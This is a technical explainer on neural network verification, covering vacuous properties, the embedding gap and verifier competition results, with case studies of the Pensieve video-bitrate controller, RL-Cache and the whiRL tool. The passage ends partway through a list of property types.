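# Checking whether proven properties of neural networks match human expectations

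## What a proof about a neural network establishes, and what people take it to mean

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated range. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Someone must first write down the statement to be proved, and the proof does not establish that it is the right one. Checking that is a separate job called validation. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), a paper on how to engineer autonomous systems, describes validation as making sure that a system's decisions will meet what its users would have wanted. Such an expectation usually exists only in words or in the head of someone who knows the task, but a verifier, the software that does the proving, accepts only inequalities over numbers.

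### Networks, policies and a small example

A feedforward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies another function to the total. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest network in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) computes max(0, 2x + 1), using one weight, one constant and one ReLU. After training sets the weights, the network is a fixed formula, often with millions of terms, so one can prove theorems about it.

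When a network has to choose among options, its last layer outputs one score per option, and the surrounding program picks the option with the highest score. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often work this way. During training, the controller tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions with good results score higher. The resulting function from observations to actions is called the controller's policy. People want proofs about the policy largely because nobody wrote it down as explicit rules.

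In a simple example, a video player's controller uses a neural network to choose between low and high quality for the next few seconds of a film. Its only input is the connection's recent throughput t, which ranges from 0 to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s). The network gives low quality a score of 3 at every throughput and high quality a score of ReLU(t − 2), and the controller picks the option with the higher score. High quality scores 2 at 4 Mbit/s and 5 at 7 Mbit/s. The two options score the same at t = 5, so the controller picks high quality above 5 Mbit/s. Real streaming controllers have more inputs, and nobody can work out their behaviour just by reading the formula, but this example is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

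### Properties, queries and answers

A property consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. It holds for a network f if every input that meets P leads to an output that meets Q. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write this as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". In the property "if t is at most 1, pick low", P is that t lies between 0 and 1, and Q is that low quality scores higher than high quality. A specification is a set of such properties meant to capture the intended behaviour.

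Verifiers work on the negation of the property, searching for an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. Any such x is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds. In the toy case, the verifier looks for a t between 0 and 1 at which ReLU(t − 2) is at least 3. None exists, because t − 2 is negative throughout that range and the ReLU returns 0. The property "If t is at least 4, pick high" is violated at t = 4, where high quality scores only 2. This counterexample doesn't show whether the network or the property is wrong. If 4 Mbit/s is enough for the high-quality film, the network is too cautious, but if the film needs 5, the author of the property chose a bad number.

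A third possible answer is "unknown". Many verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain each unit's value and carry the ranges forward to the output. Suppose another network scores high quality by ReLU(2t − 2) − ReLU(t), which equals t − 2 for t above 1. For t between 6 and 10, the first unit lies between 10 and 18 and the second between 6 and 10, so those ranges show only that the difference lies between 0 and 12. Because that range includes scores under 3, the verifier cannot confirm that the network picks high quality, although it does. The verifier can confirm this if the input range is cut into eight pieces of half a megabit. On the piece from 6 to 6.5 the score is at least 10 − 6.5 = 3.5, and on the later pieces it is higher. The strongest current verifiers combine such cutting with tighter bounds, and in some cases they must also encode the ReLU units as constraints for a solver.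 With thousands of inputs, the number of pieces can grow until the verifier runs out of time.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) divides verifiers into complete ones and faster, incomplete ones. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, a counterexample may or may not exist. Verifiers can also fail because of their own practical limitations, and such failures provide very little evidence about the network. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to find the centre of a Lego road in pictures from a small robot car. The researchers had already halved the pictures' width and height and removed the colour to make verification easier. They ran four verifiers through a common interface. One returned "unknown" after about five seconds, two rejected the network because it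 contained operations they did not support, and the fourth stopped with a generic error.

Someone who reads that "if t is at most 1, pick low" has been proven may well conclude that the controller adapts the quality to the connection. The proof does not support this, because a broken network that picks low quality at every throughput also satisfies the property. That network would also satisfy two of the most common kinds of property in the field, robustness and monotonicity. Robustness requires that small changes to the input change the output little or not at all, and this network's output never changes. Monotonicity, in this example, requires that raising the throughput never moves the choice from high to low, and this network never picks high.

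A property from the other end of the range, "if t is at least 6, pick high", distinguishes the two networks. It holds for the working controller because ReLU(t − 2) is then at least 4, which is greater than 3. In the broken controller, every t from 6 to 10 is a counterexample. The verifier can detect this difference only because someone expected high quality on a fast connection and wrote that down as a property.

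### The same condition in other units

Engineers commonly rescale measurements before a network receives them. Suppose the player now passes on x = t/10, bounded between 0 and 1, and the network's score for high quality is adjusted to ReLU(10x − 2), so that every decision stays the same. Suppose also that the property's condition is still "input at least 6". The verifier now searches for an x that is between 0 and 1, is at least 6, and makes the network pick low. No number meets the first two requirements, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports that the property holds.

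A property is vacuous if it holds only because no possible input meets its condition. This one would also hold for the broken network, and so would its opposite, "if the input is at least 6, pick low". The standard procedure does not prevent vacuous proofs. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, a specification file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the property counts as proven once a tool shows that nothing fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If the input condition is contradictory, nothing can fit the description, so the property counts as proven for any network.

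The forgotten rescaling affects the other property differently. "Input at most 1" now covers every possible input, so "pick low" fails, for instance at x = 0.8, and the verifier returns the counterexample. An engineer who looks at it will wonder why a connection of 0.8 Mbit/s gets high quality and will probably find the mistake. The vacuous property gives the engineer no counterexample to examine. A quick way to detect it is to ask the verifier for any input that meets the input condition, leaving the output free. If none exists, the property is vacuous. But this check works only if the query includes the bounds 0 and 1. Without them, the verifier finds x = 6, which stands for 60 Mbit/s, and then correctly proves that the network picks high quality on connections six times faster than any the player can have.

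Cordeiro and colleagues have a name for this distance between human terms and the numbers a network receives: the embedding gap. In their account the network f sits between an embedding function e, which turns objects in the problem's own terms into vectors, and an unembedding function u, which translates the output back. In the toy, e divides by ten and u names the option with the higher score. People care about the whole chain, or about the program that contains it, while a verifier proves things about f alone. Getting from one to the other takes three separate proofs:

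- the network has the property that the verifier checked;
- any network with that property gives the whole chain, from e through to u, the property stated in human terms;
- any chain with that property makes the surrounding program behave as required.

The middle step would reveal the forgotten 6, because a network that always picks low vacuously satisfies the property about x but does not satisfy the one about t.

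Cordeiro and colleagues also discuss a harder case than division by ten, in which an input can only be "yes" or "no" and the network receives "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Restricting the input to exactly 0 or 1 creates separate cases for the verifier, and the computation needed rises steeply as these cases accumulate. People commonly avoid this by allowing any value from 0 to 1. The verifier must then also prove the property for values such as 0.97, which mean nothing in the problem, and a counterexample at such a value may not correspond to any situation that could arise.

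Daggitt and colleagues' Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler that generates the low-level queries automatically. Verifiers otherwise need these queries written as inequalities over variables with names like x0, x1 and y0, which the team considers almost completely unintelligible to an expert in the application. The robustness of an image classifier can be stated in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the competition's format when Cordeiro and colleagues were writing. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Vehicle as the only existing attempt to let users state e and u as part of the specification. A user can still write the wrong e or the wrong 6, but a colleague who knows about video streaming has some chance of being able to read the specification that contains them.

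### Where a true proof and an expectation part

Even when the units are right, the toy controller's proofs can differ from its operator's expectations in the inputs covered, the constants used, the claim made about the output and the object modelled. The proofs can also leave out the environment.

The two useful properties cover throughputs from 0 to 1 and from 6 to 10, which is half of the range. A controller that picked high quality at 1.5 Mbit/s and low quality at 5.9 would satisfy both. For networks that take images, the uncovered part is much larger. Bukhari and colleagues observe that verification is usually limited to inputs near the available data points, because nobody can describe the set of all sensible images, and that this leaves no real guarantees for unseen data. A property can also cover too much, because a condition that is simple to write down may include inputs that never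 occur in operation. A violation on those inputs can be genuine but irrelevant in practice.

The constants can be wrong even when the inequality points the right way. If the high-quality version of the film takes 7 Mbit/s, "if t is at least 6, pick high" still holds, but it guarantees that a viewer with 6 Mbit/s gets a film that will eventually stall. In benchmarks, the constants often have no connection with use. For a VNN-COMP benchmark on networks that predict how to run a power grid, the proposers write in Ladner and colleagues that they tuned the size of the input disturbance and the permitted violation by testing whether a standard attack could easily break the property. They admit that the disturbance does not exactly match physical laws. The benchmark is good for comparing verifiers, but a grid operator could not use the resulting proofs to determine which load changes are tolerable.

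When only two qualities are available, "do not pick low" and "pick high" mean the same thing. If there is also a medium quality, they differ, and a reader may not notice which one the proof covers. The object-detection benchmark in the same competition counts a property as verified if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object correctly after the disturbance. The property allows any number of additional boxes around things that are not there, though a reader could naturally summarize it as "the detector is robust."

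A proof normally treats f as a function over the real numbers, but the player runs a program. In the toy formula, any throughput t above 5 leads to high quality. If the device first rounds throughput to whole megabits, 5.4 becomes 5 and the scores tie. Cordeiro and colleagues report that guarantees proven over real numbers do not carry over to floating-point implementations, and they cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties already proven over the reals. The organisers of VNN-COMP have run into the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its condition exactly and computed the output in one fixed version of the software.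 Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and acknowledge that the result in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

Finally, each of the toy properties concerns a single decision, but the viewer cares about the whole film. Each choice affects how much video is in reserve when the throughput next drops. The network and its environment form a closed loop, because the network's actions change the environment that supplies its next inputs. A property of f alone doesn't cover the environment.

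Daggitt and colleagues give a worked example of connecting a proof about a network to what people want from the system. A simulated car drives along a road 6 units wide in a varying cross-wind. A network with over 20,000 nodes receives the current sensor reading x of the car's sideways position and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity, f(x, y). People want the car never to leave the road. The verifier proves that whenever x and y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, f(x, y) + 2x − y stays within 1.25 of zero, a property that includes neither the road nor the wind. A second proof, which the team wrote in the proof assistant Agda, connects the two, assuming that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Their equations imply that the car's next distance from the centre line is at most 0.75 from sensor errors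 (twice the latest error plus the one before), plus 1 from the wind, plus something under 1.25 from the network. The total stays under 3, which is half the width of the road. If the sensor can be off by 0.3, the sum becomes 3.15 and the car is no longer guaranteed to stay on the road, although the proof about the network still holds.

### Why nobody specifies the whole behaviour

Some programs can be specified completely, which avoids these problems. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine always terminates and returns the factorial of its input. Turing could do this because the factorial has a mathematical definition to compare the program with. Albarghouthi considers complete specification unrealistic for neural networks, because people use them precisely for tasks that nobody can define mathematically, such as recognising a cat or translating a sentence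 correctly. People can still specify parts of the desired behaviour. Besides robustness, Albarghouthi's examples are safety properties, such as a speed that a factory robot must not exceed, and consistency, e.g. that a network describing a picture should not place A on B, B on C and C on A.

Controllers have a goal, unlike image classifiers, but the goal can also be hard to specify. Harel and colleagues argue that this is true of even a single simple goal for a complex autonomous system, giving the example of a robot that replaces a cleaning person. The specification could list actions (where and how to sweep), kinds of dirt to remove, or what the floor should look like at the end. Each version still has to account for small objects in the way, appliances that need unplugging, and the risk of breaking something. They add that such systems will meet conditions their developers could not foresee.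 The toy controller does have a complete specification, "pick high exactly when t is above 5", but anyone who can write that rule doesn't need to train a network. The networks people do train have only a few partial requirements, which will generally allow some networks that nobody wants, as "if t is at most 1, pick low" does.

### What verifiers can handle

Deciding whether a property holds is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in the worst case. What verification tools can handle in practice therefore has to be measured. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 report range from synthetic test networks with as few as 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The table lists some of these benchmarks, with the number of properties that α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner, settled within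 the time limit.

| Networks | Parameters | Settled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 hold, 47 violated |
| Computer systems, including streaming bitrate selection | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 | all hold |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | all hold |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | all hold |
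| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 | all violated |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every property of the largest network, though some of these allow only a single pixel to change, and left two fifths of the properties undecided for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proven, but some caution seems right because it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The proposers had also removed most cases with a known counterexample, so an incorrect "holds" would be hard to catch.

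Results also depend on which properties are chosen. On a new set of 60 robustness properties, for classifiers trained to be easy to certify, the winner solved 63.3%. Kaulen, who proposed the set, had picked many of them because they were slow or had timed out before. Across all 60,000 properties he drew from, the same verifier had timed out on only about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

The names of the benchmarks can also mislead, because a proof applies only to the network in the benchmark, which may not be the one the name suggests. The "YOLO" detector replaces the original's main part with a much smaller network. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. For one database application, the proposers trained a single large network to stand in for a tree of several, because verifiers could not handle the switching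 between them.

A tool's report that a property holds may also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. A claim of proof is hard to check, unlike a counterexample, so the organisers would eventually like verifiers to output their proofs in a form that separate software can check.

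The 2026 competition also included 50 monotonicity properties for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. The report does not describe this benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether the faults are in the networks or the properties.

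## A video-streaming network: decision maps and a bitrate that is never preferred

Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video, is a full-sized counterpart to the toy video player. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained it by reinforcement learning in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, and several groups have since tried to find out what it learned. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) used a verifier for this in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. They wanted network operators to be able to state properties in their own terms. They also used the verifier to draw exact pictures of Pensieve's decisions, which a person can compare with what Pensieve ought to do.

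### What Pensieve decides

A streaming service cuts a film into chunks, here about four seconds long, and stores each chunk at several bitrates. Pensieve chooses among six: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second (kbit/s). A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger download. The player keeps downloaded video in a buffer, and playback stalls when the buffer runs empty. In the original experiments, the buffer held up to 60 seconds of video. On a connection that delivers 1200 kbit/s, a 750 kbit/s chunk takes 2.5 seconds to download and adds 1.5 seconds to the buffer. An 1850 kbit/s chunk takes 6.2 seconds and drains the buffer by 2.2 seconds.

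Before each choice the network receives 25 numbers:

- the measured throughput for each of the last eight chunks;
- the download time of each of those chunks;
- the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates;
- the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and the previous bitrate.

The network has about 110,000 parameters in two hidden layers of ReLU units and an output layer with one score for each of the six bitrates. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Pensieve's player draws the bitrate at random according to these probabilities, whereas the toy player always picks the option with the highest score.

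The network learned to choose bitrates by playing films in a simulator that replayed recorded throughput, without an explicit rule to match the bitrate to the throughput. In the simplest version of the reward, each chunk earns its bitrate in Mbit/s, minus 4.3 for every second of stalling, minus the size of any change from the previous chunk's bitrate. Mao and colleagues report average rewards 12% to 25% higher than those of the best existing methods. The gain in real use may be smaller. According to *Learning in situ* (2019), a similar scheme raised the bitrate by 1.6% in a large test at Facebook, though bitrate is only one part of the reward.

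### From network to linear constraints

Dethise and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network is linear already. For a ReLU unit whose weighted inputs and constant add up to a, the encoding introduces an output y and a spare variable s, neither of which may be negative, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1. Three constraints connect them:

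- y − s = a;
- if z = 1, then s = 0;
- if z = 0, then y = 0.

If a is 2, the only solution is y = 2, s = 0, z = 1. If a is −1, the only solution is y = 0, s = 1, z = 0. In both cases y equals max(0, a), as it should. Once every switch has a value, only linear constraints remain, which solvers handle quickly. The problem is hard because the number of possible settings doubles with every unit that could be either on or off.

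Softmax is not linear, and the solver cannot represent it exactly. But a higher score always gets a higher probability, so the encoding leaves softmax out, and the solver can establish which bitrate is most probable by comparing the scores.

The encoding also needs limits on the inputs, which Dethise and colleagues call domain constraints. The previous bitrate can only be one of six values, and the buffer cannot hold more than its capacity. These limits shrink the search and rule out impossible counterexamples, such as a previous bitrate of 1000. An operator can write them by hand or let the tool infer them from training data. When inferring them, the tool treats an input with few distinct values as discrete and bounds any other input by its lowest and highest values in the data.

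Dethise and colleagues describe domain constraints as facts about the system that nothing can violate. That is true of the buffer's capacity, but a real connection can be slower than any in a data set. Mao and colleagues kept only recordings with a minimum throughput above 0.2 Mbit/s, so a proof with bounds based on their data would not cover a viewer whose connection drops to 0.1 Mbit/s.

Operators build properties from four kinds of constraint, which fix a variable to a constant, keep it within a range, restrict it to a set of values, or require that it is (or is not) the maximum of several. Suppose an operator expects the lowest bitrate, 300, whenever the buffer holds 6 seconds, the throughput is below 1250 kbit/s and the previous bitrate was 300 or 750. The first three kinds of constraint express these conditions, and the solver looks for an input that meets them but for which the score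 for 300 is not the maximum. To require that a score is the maximum, the encoding adds a 0-or-1 variable for each competing score. Each variable equals 1 exactly when the chosen score is at least as high as the competing one, and all of them must equal 1.

An operator can read such a property without seeing the solver's variables, but still has to choose the 6 and the 1250 without help from the blocks. Dethise and colleagues present the tool as usable by network operators who know nothing about formal verification, but they report no trial in which an operator wrote a property with it.

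### How to draw a decision map

Most properties in this field are based on an expectation, and checking them gives a yes or no. A decision map instead shows everything the network does within a small part of its input space, and viewers supply the expectation when they look at it.

Dethise and colleagues draw a decision map by fixing all but two inputs and using the solver to find a point where a given bitrate has the highest score. The solution also gives the setting of every switch. With those settings, the network is a linear formula in the two free inputs, so the points where the settings apply and the bitrate scores highest form a polygon whose edges can be calculated exactly. Repeating this for every other possible combination of settings fills in the rest of the map.

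The toy player is small enough to do this by hand. Give it a second input, the buffer b in seconds, and let high quality score ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(b/2 − 5), while low quality still scores 3. Two ReLUs have four settings:

| First ReLU (t above 2) | Second ReLU (b above 10) | High quality wins if |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | never, since it scores 0 |
| on | off | t is at least 5 |
| off | on | b is at least 16 |
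| on | on | t + b/2 is at least 10 |

With up to 10 seconds in the buffer, the player picks high quality only if throughput is at least 5 Mbit/s. Between 10 and 16 seconds, this threshold falls steadily from 5 to 2 Mbit/s, and from 16 seconds on, the player picks high quality at any throughput, even zero. Someone who expected a player never to pick high quality on a dead connection would notice the problem immediately, even without having thought of that property in advance.

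Testing the network on a grid of points would produce a similar picture, but it could miss a narrow region between the points, which the exact map cannot. *SyReNN*, by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, describes a tool based on the same principle, which splits a network into linear functions over low-dimensional sets of inputs. Dethise later extended his method to explanations that match whole regions of the input space to exact linear functions, according to his university, KAUST, in *Interpretation, Verification and Privacy Techniques for Improving the Trustworthiness of Neural Networks* (2023).

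### What Pensieve's maps show

Dethise and colleagues drew two maps of the bitrate Pensieve chooses as buffer and throughput vary, one with a previous bitrate of 300 kbit/s and the other with 750. The maps differ in a band between the area where the network chooses 300 and the area where it chooses 750. In that band, the network keeps whichever bitrate it used last. One would expect this from a reward that penalises changes. Without the band, the picture quality would keep changing when a connection hovered near the boundary.

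Elsewhere the two maps agree. With 6 seconds in the buffer and a throughput below 1250 kbit/s, the network chooses 300 kbit/s in both. Dethise and colleagues interpret this as safe behaviour that refills the buffer and prevents a stall. At a throughput of 1250 kbit/s, a 300 kbit/s chunk downloads in about one second, so the buffer gains about three seconds. But the map covers only one decision, not what happens to the buffer afterwards. The interpretation also fails on very slow connections, because at 200 kbit/s even the smallest chunk takes 6 seconds to download and the buffer shrinks whichever bitrate the network chooses.

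Whether the choice is good also depends on the operator's priorities. At 1250 kbit/s, a 750 kbit/s chunk would still add 1.6 seconds to the buffer, so an operator who cares more about picture quality might call the same region too cautious. With the map, the two operators can identify exactly which decisions they disagree about.

The maps fix the previous bitrate and 22 other inputs, which limits what can be concluded from them. Dethise and colleagues set the 22 inputs to their average values in the data, but when quantities depend on each other, their averages may not occur together in practice. Suppose a 4800-kilobit chunk is downloaded twice, once at 600 kbit/s in 8 seconds and once at 2400 kbit/s in 2 seconds. The average throughput is 1500 kbit/s and the average time is 5 seconds, but at 1500 kbit/s the chunk takes 3.2 seconds. Pensieve receives both throughput and download time, so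 a map based on averages can show how it responds to a combination that no connection produces.

The throughput axis has a related problem. Pensieve has eight throughput inputs, but the query for the maps, as Dethise and colleagues write it, varies only one of them. A point at 500 kbit/s would then represent one slow reading and seven average ones, whereas an operator looking at the map will probably think of a connection that has been slow for half a minute.

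The two maps may also differ in more than the previous bitrate. Their other inputs are set to averages "for the corresponding decision", which seems to mean that one map uses typical values for moments when the network chose 300 and the other for moments when it chose 750. If so, part of the band could come from those inputs. Drawing both maps with the same 22 values would show whether it does.

Drawing more maps could not cover every case, because there are 300 ways to pick two of the 25 inputs, and each allows endless choices of values for the other 23. The bad regions may also be far from any average. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) reports that Pensieve chooses much too high a bitrate when bandwidth stays scarce for a long time, a condition that involves many inputs at once.

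Dethise and colleagues write that operators can visually inspect the maps to confirm that the band is wide enough and to see where the network is conservative. This is plausible, but in the study only the researchers inspected the maps, and they already knew Pensieve well. They did not show the maps to operators or plant a fault in a network to see whether anyone would spot it.

### The bitrate that never comes first

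The study's most specific result began with an observation by Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019). In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, they ran Pensieve on recorded connections and found that it almost never chose 1200 or 2850 kbit/s. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) also reported this. It is surprising because many of the recorded connections were well suited to those bitrates. But the network might choose 1200 kbit/s under conditions missing from the recordings.

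Dethise and colleagues therefore used the solver to look for inputs at which 1200 is the most probable choice. They began with conditions that should be ideal for it: a constant measured throughput of 1200 kbit/s, a previous bitrate of 1200, and a buffer neither very full nor very empty. The solver found no such input. They then removed as many of these conditions as they could while still getting a proof, and were left with only the condition that the four most recent throughput measurements are all 1200 kbit/s. Every other input could take any value, and 1200 still never had the highest probability.

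This result is striking because it covers every possible buffer level, chunk size and previous bitrate, but it is narrower than what Dethise and colleagues claim in the introduction, where they write that no input makes this bitrate the most likely. The proof they describe later covers only inputs with four measurements of exactly 1200, and a real connection would more often produce something like 1170, 1220, 1195 and 1240. Since the network's scores change continuously, the result probably extends some way to either side of 1200, but nobody has established how far. They stopped at this condition, which suggests that the solver could not prove the general claim, but they don't say whether it ran out of time or found a counterexample.

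Dethise and colleagues also write that under this condition the network will "never" select 1200. That would be true if Pensieve's player always took the most probable bitrate, but it draws at random, so it can select 1200 whenever the probability is above zero. They explain the occasional appearance of 1200 in this way. An operator who took the proof to mean that 1200 is never selected would be surprised to see it in the logs.

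A bitrate that is never the most probable can still have a high probability. If one bitrate always has a probability of 51% and another has 49%, the player selects the second about half the time. This is unlikely for 1200, because the player rarely picks it in the recordings, but that evidence comes from testing rather than from the proof.

The solver could have checked a stronger property. In softmax, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. If another bitrate's score exceeds that of 1200 by at least 4.6, its probability is at least 99 times as high, so 1200 gets at most 1%. To prove this for a set of inputs, one would have the solver search for an input at which no other score is more than 4.6 above the score for 1200. These conditions are all linear. If no input satisfied them, the operator would know that the player picks 1200 at most 1%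 of the time on those inputs, which is closer to what "rarely selected" means in practice.

The missing bitrate is not necessarily a fault. On a steady connection of 1200 kbit/s, a player could hold 1200 and earn a reward of 1.2 per chunk, or it could repeatedly play 13 chunks at 750 followed by 9 at 1850. The average bitrate is still 1200, and the buffer gains about 20 seconds in the first phase and loses them in the second. Each round contains two changes of 1.1 Mbit/s, which together lower the reward by 2.2, or 0.1 per chunk, leaving 1.1 per chunk. Dethise, Canini and Kandula found Pensieve alternating between neighbouring bitrates in this way, with a loss below 0.15 at every bandwidth they tried.

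The network therefore loses little of the reward it was trained on by ignoring the 1200 bitrate. A viewer whose picture visibly changes about every 45 seconds on a perfectly steady connection might still object, as might an engineer who paid to store a version of every film that hardly anyone receives. They would be objecting to the reward as much as to the network.

### Missing and manipulated inputs

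Measurements can be wrong or missing, so Dethise and colleagues also checked whether Pensieve's most probable choice stays the same when some inputs take any value within their valid ranges. They ran this check around two starting points. They constructed case 1, in which the throughput is constant and the buffer is at its average level. They took case 2 from the test data because the network gave high probability to more than one bitrate there.

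| Inputs with arbitrary values | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All throughput measurements | choice can change | choice can change |
| One throughput measurement | never changes | choice can change |
| All download times | undecided after one hour | choice can change |
| Four download times | never changes | choice can change |
| Sizes of the next chunk | never changes | never changes |
| Previous bitrate | choice can change | choice can change |

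The solver answered each of these queries in 7 to 13 seconds, except for the one that timed out. In that case, it had found no combination of download times that changed the choice, but it had not covered every combination. Restricting the query to the four most recent download times was enough to get a proof.

The row on chunk sizes counts as a success for robustness, because a wrong size cannot change the network's choice in either case. Dethise and colleagues give the example of an input where the next chunk is as large at 750 kbit/s as at 4300 kbit/s, for which the choice would stay the same.

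This might well alarm a streaming engineer. Chunks at the same nominal bitrate differ in size because an action scene needs more data than a still landscape. *Learning in situ* treats this variation as a reason to choose chunks by their actual size and picture quality instead of their average bitrate. In the example, the chunk at 750 would contain 17,200 kilobits instead of 3000. On a connection of 1200 kbit/s it would take more than 14 seconds to download, so a player with 6 seconds in its buffer would stall for about 8 seconds. The network is right to disregard the size if it is an error, but if the size is correct, disregarding it interrupts the film.

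The input is the same in both situations, so the solver cannot distinguish them. The engineer's expectation could be a separate property, for instance that the network does not choose a version of the chunk that cannot arrive before the buffer runs out. For the two cases tested, the robustness proof comes close to refuting that property, because the network would still prefer the same bitrate if the chunk at that bitrate were as large as the valid range allows.

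Two cases are too few to conclude that Pensieve ignores chunk sizes altogether, but the 2019 study adds some support, since chunk sizes were not among the seven inputs that most influenced the network's decisions. The training may be the reason. Mao and colleagues evaluated Pensieve on a single video of about three minutes, and if they also trained it on only that video, it had little opportunity to learn how an unusually large chunk affects the buffer.

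Dethise and colleagues also measured how far an attacker would have to move the inputs, as a fraction of each input's range, to change the choice. An attacker who controls all 25 inputs needs to move them by up to 8.1% of their ranges in case 1 and 4.2% in case 2. One who controls only the buffer reading needs to move it by 33.5% of its range in case 1 and 14.0% in case 2. If that range is the full 60 seconds, these are errors of about 20 and 8 seconds. Finding each threshold required several solver calls and took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

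It makes sense that the network's decision is easier to change in case 2, where it was already close. But the figures cover only two points, and, like any robustness result, they would look best for a network whose output didn't depend on its input.

### A cache controller with less readable inputs

To see how far the method extends, Dethise and colleagues applied it to RL-Cache, a network that Kirilin, Sundarrajan and colleagues (2020) trained for servers that store copies of popular web content close to users. When someone requests an object that a server does not have, the server fetches it from elsewhere and decides whether to keep a copy. RL-Cache computes a probability of keeping it from eight features: the object's size, four measures of how recently people requested it, the frequency of requests, the frequency divided by the size, and the frequency multiplied by the size.

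RL-Cache uses exponential linear units instead of ReLUs. An exponential linear unit returns a positive total unchanged but maps a negative total x to α(eˣ − 1), where α is a positive constant. A linear solver cannot represent this curve, so Dethise and colleagues replaced it with a shifted ReLU, which with α = 1 is max(−1, x). The two functions agree for positive totals and differ most at x = −1, where the original gives −0.63 and the replacement gives −1. They report that in the trained network the difference is generally negligible and does not change the output. They also acknowledge that the replacement weakens the guarantee, because the solver now proves properties of a slightly different network. Using more line segments would approximate the curve more closely but increase run times, and the result would still not be exact.

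The inputs make it harder to state an expectation, because RL-Cache transforms the numbers an operator can reason about, such as an object's size or the time since its last request, before the network receives them. This is the embedding gap again, and Dethise and colleagues deal with it by translating the property. If the transformation turns every range into one or a few ranges, the tool can rewrite the operator's condition in the network's units and check each range separately. With a logarithm to base 10, for example, "size between 10 and 1000" would become "between 1 and 3". The translation covers ranges and sets of values, but a condition that compares two features could become a curve, which the solver cannot handle.

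Translating the features one by one also loses the connections between them. Suppose size and frequency may each lie between 1 and 2 in some unit. Frequency divided by size then lies between 0.5 and 2, and frequency times size lies between 1 and 4. A solver given only these ranges may consider an object whose size and frequency are both 1 but whose quotient is 2 and product is 4. No such object can exist, so a counterexample may be useless, but a proof over these ranges remains valid.

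Dethise and colleagues suggest that an operator might want to know, for example, whether the network would admit a small, recently requested object over a large one that nobody has requested in a long time. They did not report an answer. They ran only properties they called "trivial" on RL-Cache, such as listing the switch settings that lead to a given output, to test whether the encoding could handle such a network.

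## Three networked systems tested against paired requirements

The decision maps and proofs for Pensieve each cover a single decision. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) verified sequences of decisions, in which each action affects what the network receives next. They applied their tool, whiRL, to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve; Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet; and DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster. For each controller, they wrote some requirements that it take advantage of good conditions and others that it hold back in bad ones. A network that always does the same thing can satisfy one kind of requirement but not both.

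whiRL has a forerunner, Verily, which Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, tried on similar controllers, and a successor, whiRL 2.0, by Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Guy Katz and Michael Schapira worked on all three tools, and Schapira also helped to develop Aurora, so at least one person behind the requirements knew that controller well.

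### From one decision to a sequence

In whiRL, a state is one complete input to the network. The user supplies a set of initial states and a transition relation T(x, x′), which is true if state x′ can follow state x. What follows depends on the network's action and on the environment's response, so a state usually has many possible successors. The user then writes one of three kinds of property:

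- A safety property requires that nothing bad happens. A run of states violates it by reaching a bad state.
- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A run violates it by entering a loop that contains no good state.
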